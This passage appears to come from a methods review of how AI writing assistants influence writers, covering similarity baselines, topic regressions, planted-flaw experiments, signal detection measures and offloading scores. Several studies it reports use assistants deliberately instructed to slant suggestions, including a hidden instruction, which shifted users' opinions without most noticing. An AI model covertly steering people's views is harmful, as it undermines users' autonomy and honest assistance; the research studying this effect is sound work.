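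Researchers can look for influence from suggestions that a writer never accepted by comparing those suggestions with the finished text. They then have to work out how similar the two would have been if the writer had never seen the suggestions.

### Scoring the resemblance

Welzel and Vincent based both of their writing tasks on O. Henry's story "After Twenty Years". In the story, Bob returns to the site of an old restaurant to meet his friend Jimmy, who has become a policeman and realises that Bob is a wanted man. The AI suggested a complete answer for the analytical task, which described Bob's decision to wait as loyal but misguided, and an outline for the creative task, with five points about Jimmy's feelings. Everyone who had AI help with a task saw the same suggestion, which didn't change as they wrote.

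Welzel and Vincent compared each response with the suggestion in four ways:

- **Word overlap** (the Jaccard similarity) is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Structural similarity** starts by reducing each word to its dictionary form and labelling its part of speech, so "waited" becomes "wait (verb)". A program gives each of these terms a weight, which is higher if the term is frequent but concentrated in few sentences. It then compares the two lists of weights, a and b, by their cosine, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|), which is 0 if the texts share no terms.
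- **Meaning similarity** is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts, and ranges from −1 to 1.
- **Sentiment match** labels each sentence as positive, negative or neutral and measures how well the labels in the two texts agree, from 0 to 1.

Structural similarity doesn't really measure grammar, because its terms still contain the words. Two sentences with the same structure but different vocabulary would score 0.

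Word overlap is easy to calculate but can miss a paraphrase. The suggestion "Because it reminds me of home" and the paraphrase "since it takes me back to my childhood" share two of twelve distinct words, which gives a score of 0.17. "Pizza because it is so versatile" shares two of ten with the same suggestion and scores 0.20, so it counts as closer than the paraphrase.

| Score | Without AI | With AI | p |
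|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structural similarity | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning similarity | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment match | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The column without AI is the baseline. To calculate it, Welzel and Vincent compared a suggestion with responses from people who had never seen it. These responses had a meaning similarity of 0.642 to the suggestion because they answered the same question about the same story. The similarity with AI was 0.676. Without the baseline, this could be mistaken for strong evidence that people had followed the AI, but only the difference of 0.034 could be due to the suggestion, and it could also be due to chance.

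The baseline has to come from the same task as the AI-assisted writing. Without AI, meaning similarity averaged 0.670 in the analytical task and 0.615 in the creative one. This gap is larger than the effect of the AI, so using the other task's baseline could make the effect disappear or appear more than twice as large.

The effects are small in practical terms. If the response and the suggestion each contained 100 different words, the rise in word overlap would mean they shared 19 or 20 words instead of 17. Welzel and Vincent ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they describe the results as exploratory. With a standard correction for the four tests in the table, only the sentiment result would remain significant.

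However, the design of these tests also makes real effects harder to detect. Each person had AI help with only one task, so every within-person comparison is between an analytical text and a creative one. For sentiment match, the difference between the tasks accounts for about half of the variance in these comparisons. A test that controlled for the task would remove this noise and probably show a clearer effect.

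The results for each task support this. In the analytical task, word overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128 and sentiment match from 0.070 to 0.147. Both increases would remain significant after correction for the eight tests Welzel and Vincent ran within tasks. In the creative task, only sentiment match rose significantly, from 0.011 to 0.036, and that increase wouldn't remain significant after correction. An outline contains few words for a story to share, so a writer who followed all five points could easily score low on these measures.

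The scores also combine copied phrases, paraphrases and borrowed attitudes, so they don't isolate the influence of text that people read and chose not to use. Because the suggestion was fixed, the experiment can't show how people respond to an assistant that keeps offering new text as they write. But a fixed suggestion is useful for research because the writer's draft can't have influenced it.

### Topics in the suggestions and in the essays

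Bhat and colleagues used logs from the 2023 experiment on social media to study an interactive assistant. Of the 1,291 sessions, 423 had an assistant that favoured social media, 406 had one that criticised it, and 462 had no AI.

Tracing ideas through these sessions required a list of topics. The researchers took 30% of the text, from both writers and suggestions, and had GPT-3.5 propose up to three topics for each sentence. A clustering program sorted the resulting several thousand topics into 40 groups, which two researchers merged and split by hand until 20 remained. "Anxiety" and "depression", for example, became part of "mental health". GPT-4o then divided the texts into segments and assigned each one a topic, leaving out general statements such as "social media is good for society".

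The researchers checked whether samples of the labels were plausible, which is a looser test than measuring how often the labels agree with human ones. GPT-4o labelled both the suggestions and the essays, so a topic it assigned too readily would seem common in both.

They then fitted a regression to predict a topic's share of the essays from its share of the suggestions, using 40 data points, one for each topic with each assistant. For example, "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in essays written with it.

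The slope was 0.64, so a topic whose share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher made up about 6.4 points more of the essay text. Topics' shares of the suggestions explained 85% of the variation in their shares of the essay text.

Some of this relationship is trivial, because a writer who accepts a suggested sentence about addiction adds that topic to the essay. Bhat and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the words people typed themselves, and ran further regressions on individual writers.

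| Relationship with the suggestions | Whole essay | Words the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share per 10 points more of the suggestions | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Variation between topics explained | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic per suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

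If a topic appears in 20% of essays by people who saw no suggestions about it, odds 3.97 times as high would raise this to 50%, and odds 1.65 times as high would raise it to 29%.

The right-hand column comes closer to measuring influence without acceptance, but it includes a lot of text written after an acceptance. One interviewee accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain why, using personal experience. That explanation counts as the writer's own words even though the accepted sentence prompted it, so excluding accepted words doesn't remove the effect of accepting them. Researchers could get closer by looking only at topics on which a writer had accepted nothing.

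Essay length also confounds the word counts. People who write longer essays pause more often, see more suggestions about every topic and write more about every topic. The regression behind the figure of 1.95 extra words has only the number of suggestions as a predictor, so it would show a positive relationship even if nobody read the suggestions.

### Which came first

Interactive suggestions also depend on the draft. Someone who types "my sister can't put her phone down" will probably see a suggestion about addiction and then write more about addiction. The suggestion and the topic would be correlated, but the writer's own plan would have caused both.

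This experiment provides direct evidence that drafts steered the suggestions. While building the assistants, Jakesch and colleagues found that the model's suggestions stopped supporting its assigned opinion if a writer argued strongly for the other side. They added a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to correct this. In the finished version, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the assigned opinion, compared with 62% of the endings it suggested for sentences the writer had already begun.

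None of the regressions accounts for whether the suggestion about a topic came before the writer's first mention of it. The analysis of 40 data points also doesn't account for some topics being popular with everyone. If both people and language models tend to bring up addiction when they discuss social media, the topic will be common in the suggestions and in the essays even if the suggestions have no effect. The 85% therefore overstates how much the assistants influenced the essays.

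Random assignment provides better evidence, because writers' plans didn't determine which assistant they received. Compared with people without AI, the group with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and the group with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Writers' own plans can't fully explain these differences, so the assistants must have changed what people wrote about. But the comparison uses whole essays, about 31% of which was accepted text, so it doesn't establish how much the assistants changed the rest.

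Researchers could estimate this influence by running the same assistants on the essays written without AI. At every pause, the software would generate a suggestion and keep it hidden. Suppose that 30% of the new topics in hidden suggestions later appeared in the writer's own words, compared with 45% of the new topics in suggestions that people saw. The 30% would reflect how well the model predicts where a draft is going, and the 15-point difference would estimate its influence. This would be a no-AI baseline like Welzel and Vincent's, adapted to suggestions that change with the draft. Bhat and colleagues have already simulated when suggestions would have appeared in these sessions, so the main remaining step is to generate the text.

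### Changes in opinion

The 2023 experiment also measured whether the assistants affected what people thought. Jakesch and colleagues first had 500 other people judge the opinions in the participants' 9,223 sentences. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

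In the survey afterwards, 45% of the people who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average answer moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 with the critical one. A shift of 0.22 is modest. If you picked one person at random from those who used the favourable assistant and one from those who wrote alone, the first would have the more positive view about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no shift. The effect on the essays was more than twice as large, at about 0.5 standard deviations, as you would expect if some people accepted sentences without adopting the opinions in them.

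About one in four participants with an assistant accepted no suggestions. The survey results average these participants with those who did accept suggestions, so they can't show whether reading suggestions alone was enough to change someone's mind.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues examined the influence of suggestions that writers never accepted in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group received inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had neither.

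On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the inline suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information alone probably doesn't explain the shift. But people saw the list only once, before they started writing, while the inline suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

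In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. People who got biased suggestions shifted toward the position those suggestions favored, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

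Some participants received a warning about the bias before writing, and others learned of it afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped." The earlier warning should have had some effect if participants failed to reject slanted suggestions only because they didn't know about the slant.

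#### People who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and according to Dolan, their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci was less specific, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". An average that includes these people could shift even if their own views didn't. If 70% of people moved by 0.64 points and the other 30% didn't move, the average shift would still be about 0.45. The claim that exposure alone is enough to shift attitudes therefore depends on a separate analysis of the people who accepted nothing.

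Comparing people who accepted no suggestions with a control group introduces selection bias, because people choose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer, so those who accept none probably include a larger share of opponents of the AI's position than the control group does. If they still end up closer to that position than the control group, the suggestions probably moved them by more than the difference between the groups.

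Knowing each person's earlier opinion helps, but comparing it with their later answer can overstate the AI's influence. People who give an extreme answer in one survey tend to give a more moderate one the next time because answers vary. If most people who accept no suggestions start out strongly opposed to the AI's position, their answers will drift toward it even without any influence. The fairest comparison is with people in the control group who started with the same opinion.

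Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with a chatbot in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They randomly gave 55 of 100 people access to it for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They separated the 28 who used it little or not at all from the 27 who had it write much of their text. The heavy users' essays were far more likely to stay neutral on the question. But people with no firm view may be more likely to let a chatbot write for them, so their neutrality may partly explain their heavy use.

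If people who refuse every suggestion still change their minds, this would also help explain how the influence works. Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities. People may adjust their stated views to match what they have written, they may infer their views from it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. Only the third could work on someone whose essay stayed exactly as it would have been without the suggestions, because the first two require the person's own text to have moved toward the AI's side.

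### What writers say about their own influence

Researchers have also asked writers directly, with quite different results depending on the question.

| Study | Writers who said so |
|---|---|
| Welzel and Vincent | 37 of 47 had used the suggestion |
| Welzel and Vincent | 28 of 47 would have done the task differently without it |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 34% of those who shared the assistant's view said it had inspired or changed their thinking |
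| Jakesch and colleagues | About 20% of those who didn't share its view said the same |

The figures from Welzel and Vincent may be higher because their participants had one conspicuous suggestion beside the text box and were asked whether they had used it. Writers can more easily remember consulting an outline than judge whether a sentence suggested in grey text changed their argument. They can also use a suggestion and still feel in control. One of Bhat's interviewees denied any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". This is good evidence that the writer was selective, but they were still choosing among options the assistant had supplied.

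Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence, but the figures in the table are weak evidence for this. The share of people who called social media good rose by ten percentage points with the favourable assistant. In principle, that could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer, and more than one in ten said the assistant had affected their thinking. Many of those who denied any influence may therefore have been right.

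Answers to another question are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew that both assistants were one-sided. Only 10% of the people who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. Science News reports that in the later experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people who got biased suggestions called them balanced. Writers can hardly correct for a slant they don't notice, although the failed warnings suggest that noticing it may not be enough.

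People do seem to notice when a chatbot has written most of their text. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users were more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

Self-reports can also reveal influence that text comparisons miss. In Welzel and Vincent's creative task, 22 of the 23 people with the outline said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who had the complete answer in the analytical task. Yet similarity scores rose much more in the analytical task. The people with the outline probably did use it, since a story can take its direction from an outline without sharing many of its words. Of the 37 people who reported using a suggestion in either task, 22 mentioned that it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned its wording.

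Writers can't observe the text they would have written without the suggestion. When 28 people say they would have done the task differently, they are predicting, as are those who say they wouldn't have. The no-AI baseline can test these predictions only on average.

Even writers' memories of their own opinions may be unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because stating a view can make people stick to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions nearly the same, but the recalled opinions differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant, so some people had apparently revised their memory of their earlier views.

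Naaman avoids this problem in his own work by writing down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Researchers could have participants do the same, to record each person's ideas before the first suggestion. But people who have just written down their ideas may be harder to influence than people who start with an empty page.

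## Planted flaws: separating misplaced acceptance from useful acceptance

The measures so far can show that an assistant influenced a writer, but not that the writer was wrong to follow it. Researchers can test this by putting errors into some suggestions and comparing how often people accept the flawed and sound ones. Suppose Maya and Tom each see ten sound suggestions and ten flawed ones. Maya accepts nine sound suggestions and one flawed one, and Tom accepts five of each. Both accept half of the suggestions, but only Maya can tell good suggestions from bad.

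The experiment needs both kinds of suggestion. If every suggestion contained an error, someone who rejected them all without reading would look perfectly careful.

### Language mistakes in a cover letter

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in suggestions people saw while writing. In supervised sessions, 48 people had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job at an invented company, using a modified version of CoAuthor's editor. The software had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to include a spelling or grammar mistake. The researchers chose language mistakes over wrong facts or an unsuitable tone because language mistakes are easy to fix and people rarely disagree about them.

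Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the editor. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the editor produced its suggestions. Those who watched the longer video accepted more flawed suggestions per word, and the grammar checker Grammarly found more mistakes per word in their letters. Rismani and colleagues had expected the explanation to make people more careful. They suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

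The evidence for this is weak. In a pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the short video and 11% of those accepted by people who saw the long one. In the main experiment, the long-video group also had fewer native English speakers (10 of 24, compared with 16 of 24 in the short-video group), and people may find it harder to notice a wrong verb ending in a second language. The researchers found no significant effect of native language, but with 48 people they could easily have missed one.

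Each pilot percentage is an error ratio, the number of flawed suggestions a person accepted divided by the total number they accepted. Someone who chose blindly would have an error ratio of about 40%, because two in five suggestions were flawed, so even 22% means people were avoiding some of the flawed suggestions. The ratio depends on how many flaws the researchers plant, so it is hard to compare between experiments.

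An accepted flaw also doesn't always reach the final text. One participant recalled, "I did take one and then just remove the part that was wrong". The log records this as accepting a flawed suggestion, although the writer noticed the mistake and may have saved time. To measure overreliance, researchers therefore need to check whether the planted mistake remains in the final text.

### Four sound revisions and four flawed ones

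Tao and colleagues planted errors of content as well as form. After each student in their data science course drafted a research proposal, GPT-4.1 wrote eight revisions tailored to that draft, one sound and one flawed for each of the proposal's four parts.

| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Adds accurate, relevant theory | Adds an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
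| Data | Adds useful details about data collection | Recommends an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Improves the method in a feasible way | Draws a logically wrong conclusion from possible results |
| Writing | Fixes a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | Moves the main hypothesis behind a long background section |

One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions. All 76 flawed ones had the intended flaw, but five of the 76 that were supposed to be sound had problems too, such as overstating a theory. The interface displayed a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

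The main comparison is between 65 students randomly assigned to accept or reject each suggestion and 64 assigned to do the same and write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Decisions only | Decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 (31%) | 10 of 64 (16%) |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
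| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Requiring students to give reasons lowered their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points, and the drop was significant for each of the four flaws. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but that could easily be due to chance. Overall acceptance fell from 73% to about 64%. From that drop alone, we couldn't tell whether students had become more discerning or only more reluctant to accept suggestions.

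Fewer students accepted everything when they had to give reasons, but the evidence is borderline. Tao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.068 from a chi-square test with a conservative correction. Without the correction, it would be 0.042.

The students who accepted everything without giving reasons took less than seven seconds per suggestion, including reading. Those who gave reasons took longer, but writing eight reasons, even careless ones, takes time, so the extra time doesn't prove that these students thought harder.

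The experiment also can't show why giving reasons helped. Students may have benefited from explaining themselves or from spending more time on the suggestions. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues argue against this last explanation because students didn't become more suspicious of sound suggestions. But a hint could also have made students read more closely, which would have helped them reject the flawed suggestions and keep the sound ones. To test whether extra time is enough, the researchers propose adding a group that does an equally long writing task without evaluating the suggestions.

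#### A faulty third condition

Another 62 students first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. A configuration error prevented those who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so Tao and colleagues could use only the first choice. Of the 62, 20 (32%) accepted everything, almost the same proportion as among those who had to decide on each suggestion separately.

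Tao and colleagues conclude that adding clicks doesn't make people deliberate. This may be right, but the groups are small, and the data are compatible with a true difference of about 15 percentage points in either direction. Separate decisions could still have a sizeable effect.

#### What the students wrote

Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were shallow. The most common was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students applied a general rule without checking whether it fit the case, like one who accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the claim in the suggestion that it would improve the proposal's flow.

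Students could also reject a flawed suggestion without finding the flaw. Only 14 of the 64 mentioned a factual problem with the invented theory or its references. More students, 24, said they rejected it because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Some seemed to think that a proposal shouldn't mention evidence against its own position. This belief helped them reject an invented theory, but it would also make them reject a real and important objection.

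The logical error was easier to find. Twenty-two of the reasons for rejecting the flawed analysis identified the faulty logic. Students can check an inference by thinking it through, but they need outside knowledge or a search to find out that a theory doesn't exist.

The 41% acceptance rate therefore overstates how well students judged the suggestions, since some of their rejections were lucky. Tao and colleagues also didn't assess the revised drafts, so the rate doesn't show that the proposals improved.

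### Telling sound from flawed, and the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well writers can tell sound suggestions from flawed ones and how readily they accept suggestions in general. It assumes that every suggestion gives the writer an impression of its quality. Sound suggestions usually make a better impression than flawed ones, but the impressions form two bell curves that overlap. The writer accepts any suggestion whose apparent quality is above a certain threshold.

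Two formulas describe the result:

sensitivity: d′ = z(share of sound suggestions accepted) − z(share of flawed suggestions accepted)

tendency to accept: c = −½ × [z(share of sound accepted) + z(share of flawed accepted)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations, and that a d′ of 0 means someone can't tell the two kinds apart. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to decisions made with AI advice. A person with a negative c tends to accept advice, and a person with a positive c tends to reject it.

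These are the results for the students in the proposal experiment:

| | Decisions only | Decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| z(sound accepted) | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| z(flawed accepted) | 0.39 | −0.23 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Tendency to accept, c | −0.63 | −0.43 |

With a d′ of 0.49, a randomly chosen sound suggestion would seem better than a randomly chosen flawed one about 64% of the time. With a d′ of 1.31, that rises to about 82%. The students who gave reasons mainly became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. They were still inclined to accept suggestions, but somewhat less so.

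These values only approximate the sensitivity of individual students, because they come from acceptance rates pooled across each group. Suppose an eager student accepts 98% of sound suggestions and 50% of flawed ones, while a strict student accepts 50% and 2%. Each has a d′ of 2.05. Together they accept 74% of sound suggestions and 26% of flawed ones, which gives a d′ of 1.29. The pooled value understates both students' sensitivity because they have different thresholds for accepting a suggestion.

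The same thing probably happened here. In the statistical model that Tao and colleagues used, each student has their own tendency to accept. Dividing the model's estimates by about 1.7 converts them to the d′ scale, which gives roughly 0.6 without reasons and 1.6 with them.

Calculating d′ separately for every student would not work well with eight suggestions. A student who accepts all four sound suggestions has a rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. A student who made no mistakes would have a d′ of 2.56, and accepting a single flawed suggestion would lower it to 1.81. Because one click changes the score so much, researchers would need many more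 suggestions per student to measure individuals well.

### Errors that people failed to point out

Some experiments count a mistake when a participant doesn't mention a planted flaw, whether or not the flaw ends up in anyone's text. One example is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can continue, such as giving written reasons in the student experiment.

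The 214 participants, recruited through Prolific, each reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, everyone saw the same plan of the steps the AI system would take and the same draft based on it. Three of the five plans had a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps, and the error carried over into the draft.

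Participants rated whether the output was ready to use, went through the forcing function for their group, rated the output again, and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues promised a bonus for good feedback and used the feedback to judge overreliance and underreliance.

The "assumptions" group had to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI system had assumed. The "what if" group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

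Overreliance was lowest in the "assumptions" group and highest in the "what if" group, the only two groups that differed significantly (p = 0.008). The test result implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or nearly universal. The "assumptions" group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that the exercise is better than doing nothing.

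The p-value is also too low, because the reported effect size matches a test that treated 285 judgements as independent, even though each of the 95 people in the two groups made three of them.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a further analysis that accounts for repeated judgements, but its results contradict their main results. This analysis estimates accuracy, the share of all five tasks on which people correctly reported whether there was an error.

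| Group | People | Published accuracy | Accuracy if the labels are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |

In the main results, the "assumptions" group was the most accurate, followed by "both", the control group and "what if". The estimates published for the further analysis reverse this order. In that analysis, people were also more accurate on tasks with errors, whereas in the main results they were less accurate. Most likely, the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case the last column is right. Even then, the analysis gives conflicting results on whether the "assumptions" group differed from the control group, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.33.

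People who fail to flag an error would not necessarily adopt it. Participants in this experiment never had to use the drafts. Someone might notice an irrelevant step in the plan but think it not worth mentioning, or miss it in the review but remove it when preparing the text for a colleague. In the proposal experiment, by contrast, the software rewrote the student's draft to include every accepted suggestion.

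| Experiment | What counts as a mistake | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Inserting a suggestion with a language error | The writer may correct it afterwards |
| Tao and colleagues | Telling the software to apply a flawed revision | A student may reject it for a bad reason |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Accepting a faulty output in written feedback | The person may see the error and not mention it |

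### Comparing with an unaided first answer

Even if a flawed suggestion does reach the final text, the writer might have made the same mistake alone. Decision researchers deal with this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures that use this first answer:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the correct advice ÷ times their first answer was wrong and the advice was right

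relative self-reliance = times the person kept their correct answer ÷ times their first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose someone judges whether 100 tweets are positive or negative. On 20 tweets, their first answer is wrong and the AI system is right. They switch on 12 of these, so their relative AI reliance is 0.6. On another 10 tweets, their first answer is right and the AI system is wrong. They keep their answer on nine of these, so their relative self-reliance is 0.9. The other 70 tweets don't count, because the person's first answer matched the AI system's.

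These measures come from a framework published only in 2023, but Raees and Papangelis already found them in nearly half the experiments they reviewed.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and book reviews. People switched to the AI system's answer 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their first answer was right.

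Putting the decision experiments' 34% and 20% into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The students who decided without giving reasons had a d′ of 0.49 and a c of −0.63. Both groups were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad, but the people in the decision experiments leaned toward rejecting it and the students toward accepting it. The tasks were very different, so the close match is partly luck. The opposite leanings make sense, though, because someone who has just given an answer has to abandon it to follow the advice, while a student who accepts a suggested theory can keep everything already in the draft.

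Writers often have no such first answer. The students' drafts are close to being one, but a draft that doesn't mention a national dataset doesn't show whether the student considered and rejected one.

Researchers could ask students about specific points before showing them the suggestions. For example, they could ask whether the hypothesis should come before or after the background, and count a later change to the wrong order as a failure of self-reliance. However, these questions might lead students to guess what the experiment is about or to defend their earlier answers.

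### From the experiment to ordinary writing

Planted flaws have to be plausible, and researchers need to be certain that they are flaws. Spelling mistakes are clearly flaws, but current language models rarely misspell words, so a writer may have good reason to stop checking the models' spelling. Invented references and irrelevant advice are more like the mistakes that models make, but they are harder to judge. Some readers might not agree that putting the background before the hypothesis is a flaw, since many research papers begin that way.

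#### When half the suggestions are wrong

Tao and colleagues planted flaws in half of the suggestions so that a single session would reveal enough mistakes. They note that current models produce far fewer flawed suggestions, and they warn against reading the acceptance rates as estimates of what students do in real life.

The share of flawed suggestions also affects whether accepting everything is foolish. The table shows how many wrong decisions people would make per 100 suggestions if their acceptance rates stayed the same. A wrong decision is accepting a flawed suggestion or rejecting a sound one.

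| | 50 of 100 flawed | 5 of 100 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 5 |
| Decide without giving reasons | 42 | 21 |
| Decide and give reasons | 28 | 15 |

Accepting everything is the worst of the three strategies when half the suggestions are flawed, but it leads to the fewest wrong decisions when only five in 100 are, because the students who choose which suggestions to accept reject many sound ones. It also takes the least time.

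When five of 100 suggestions are flawed, the students who give reasons accept about three fewer flawed suggestions than someone who accepts everything, but they also reject about 13 sound ones. Their care is worthwhile if accepting a flawed suggestion is more than about four and a half times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. An invented reference in a research proposal could easily be that harmful, but an awkward phrase in a routine email probably isn't.

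People's acceptance rates may also change with the share of flaws. Students who have just seen an invented theory may become suspicious of the next suggestion. Someone who has seen 50 sound suggestions in a row may stop reading carefully and miss a flawed one. In that case, the experiment's 65% would understate how often people accept the rare flaws in everyday use.

#### Not knowing better

A student who accepts an invented theory may be deferring to the AI system, or may know too little about the subject to doubt it. Tao and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right because the activity was anonymous and they had not tested what the students knew. They worry that asking for reasons mostly helps students who already know the literature, and so could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

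Researchers could estimate how much of this acceptance is due to missing knowledge by showing the same suggestions to other students in the course and attributing them to a classmate. Deference to the AI system is the better explanation if these students accept the invented theory much less often than those who were told it came from AI, but if the rates are the same, the mistake had little to do with AI.

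A student who has never heard of a theory can still look it up, so not knowing it is only a partial excuse for accepting it. One student who did look reported that the theory "cannot be verified" and that the journal's name sounded made up. It would therefore be useful to record whether students checked references as well as whether they accepted them.

#### When little is at stake

The students' proposals were ungraded, and the people who reviewed the AI-written drafts would never send them to anyone, so these participants had less reason to be careful than someone who will have to answer for the text. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely when a mistake matters more to them, for example when writing an email to their boss rather than judging the tone of a tweet. In 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often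 doing tasks unrelated to their expertise. Experts with more at stake might catch more flaws, but they might also have less time to look for them.

#### Voice and taste

Planted flaws don't measure the loss of a writer's own voice, because a suggestion like the one about pizza contains no mistake that a researcher could mark in advance.

The method could still work if the writer supplied the standard for judging suggestions. Before writing an essay about food, participants could note which dish they want to write about, what they like about it and one memory of it. The software could then offer some suggestions that fit these notes and others that contradict them. Someone who noted down an aunt's fish curry and then accepted a sentence about pizza would have departed from their plan. Researchers would have to ask afterwards whether the writer regretted accepting the sentence, since people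 sometimes change their minds for good reasons while writing.

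## Work handed to the assistant, and writing after it is taken away

A student who asks a chatbot for an argument and an outline, then writes every sentence alone, has an AI share of 0 and accepts no flawed text, even though much of the thinking may have come from the chatbot. To measure reliance that accepted text doesn't show, researchers can either estimate how much work the assistant saved or take the assistant away and test how well people do without it.

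### Counting the steps a person skipped

The offloading score, which Padmakumar and colleagues proposed, compares the steps someone took with the steps they would have needed without AI:

offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the estimated number they would have taken without AI. The score is 0 if the AI tool saved no steps and approaches 1 if it saved nearly all of them.

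Here is an invented example, in which someone uses a chatbot to write the email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

| Steps with the chatbot | Estimated steps without it |
|---|---|
| Looks up the dates | Looks up the dates |
| Asks the chatbot for a draft | Finds an old email to copy, decides what to say, writes the request, explains who will cover the work, softens the opening |
| Corrects the dates in the draft | Rereads and corrects the email |
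| Sends it | Sends it |

The writer took four steps with the chatbot and would have needed eight without it, so the score is (8 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.5. But someone who often asks for leave might write the whole email in one step. That person would have needed only four steps without the chatbot, so their score would be 0 even if they used it in the same way. Padmakumar and colleagues' method would give both people the same score because it estimates how many steps an average user would need.

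The estimate comes from a language model. A program records clicks, key presses and screenshots, and one model groups them into steps. Another model, GPT-5.2, picks out the steps that involved AI and lists what a person would have done instead. Its instructions specify steps larger than a key press and smaller than writing an entire file. The score might therefore barely reflect inline suggestions, since writing the sentence about fish curry could count as one step whether or not the writer pressed Tab.

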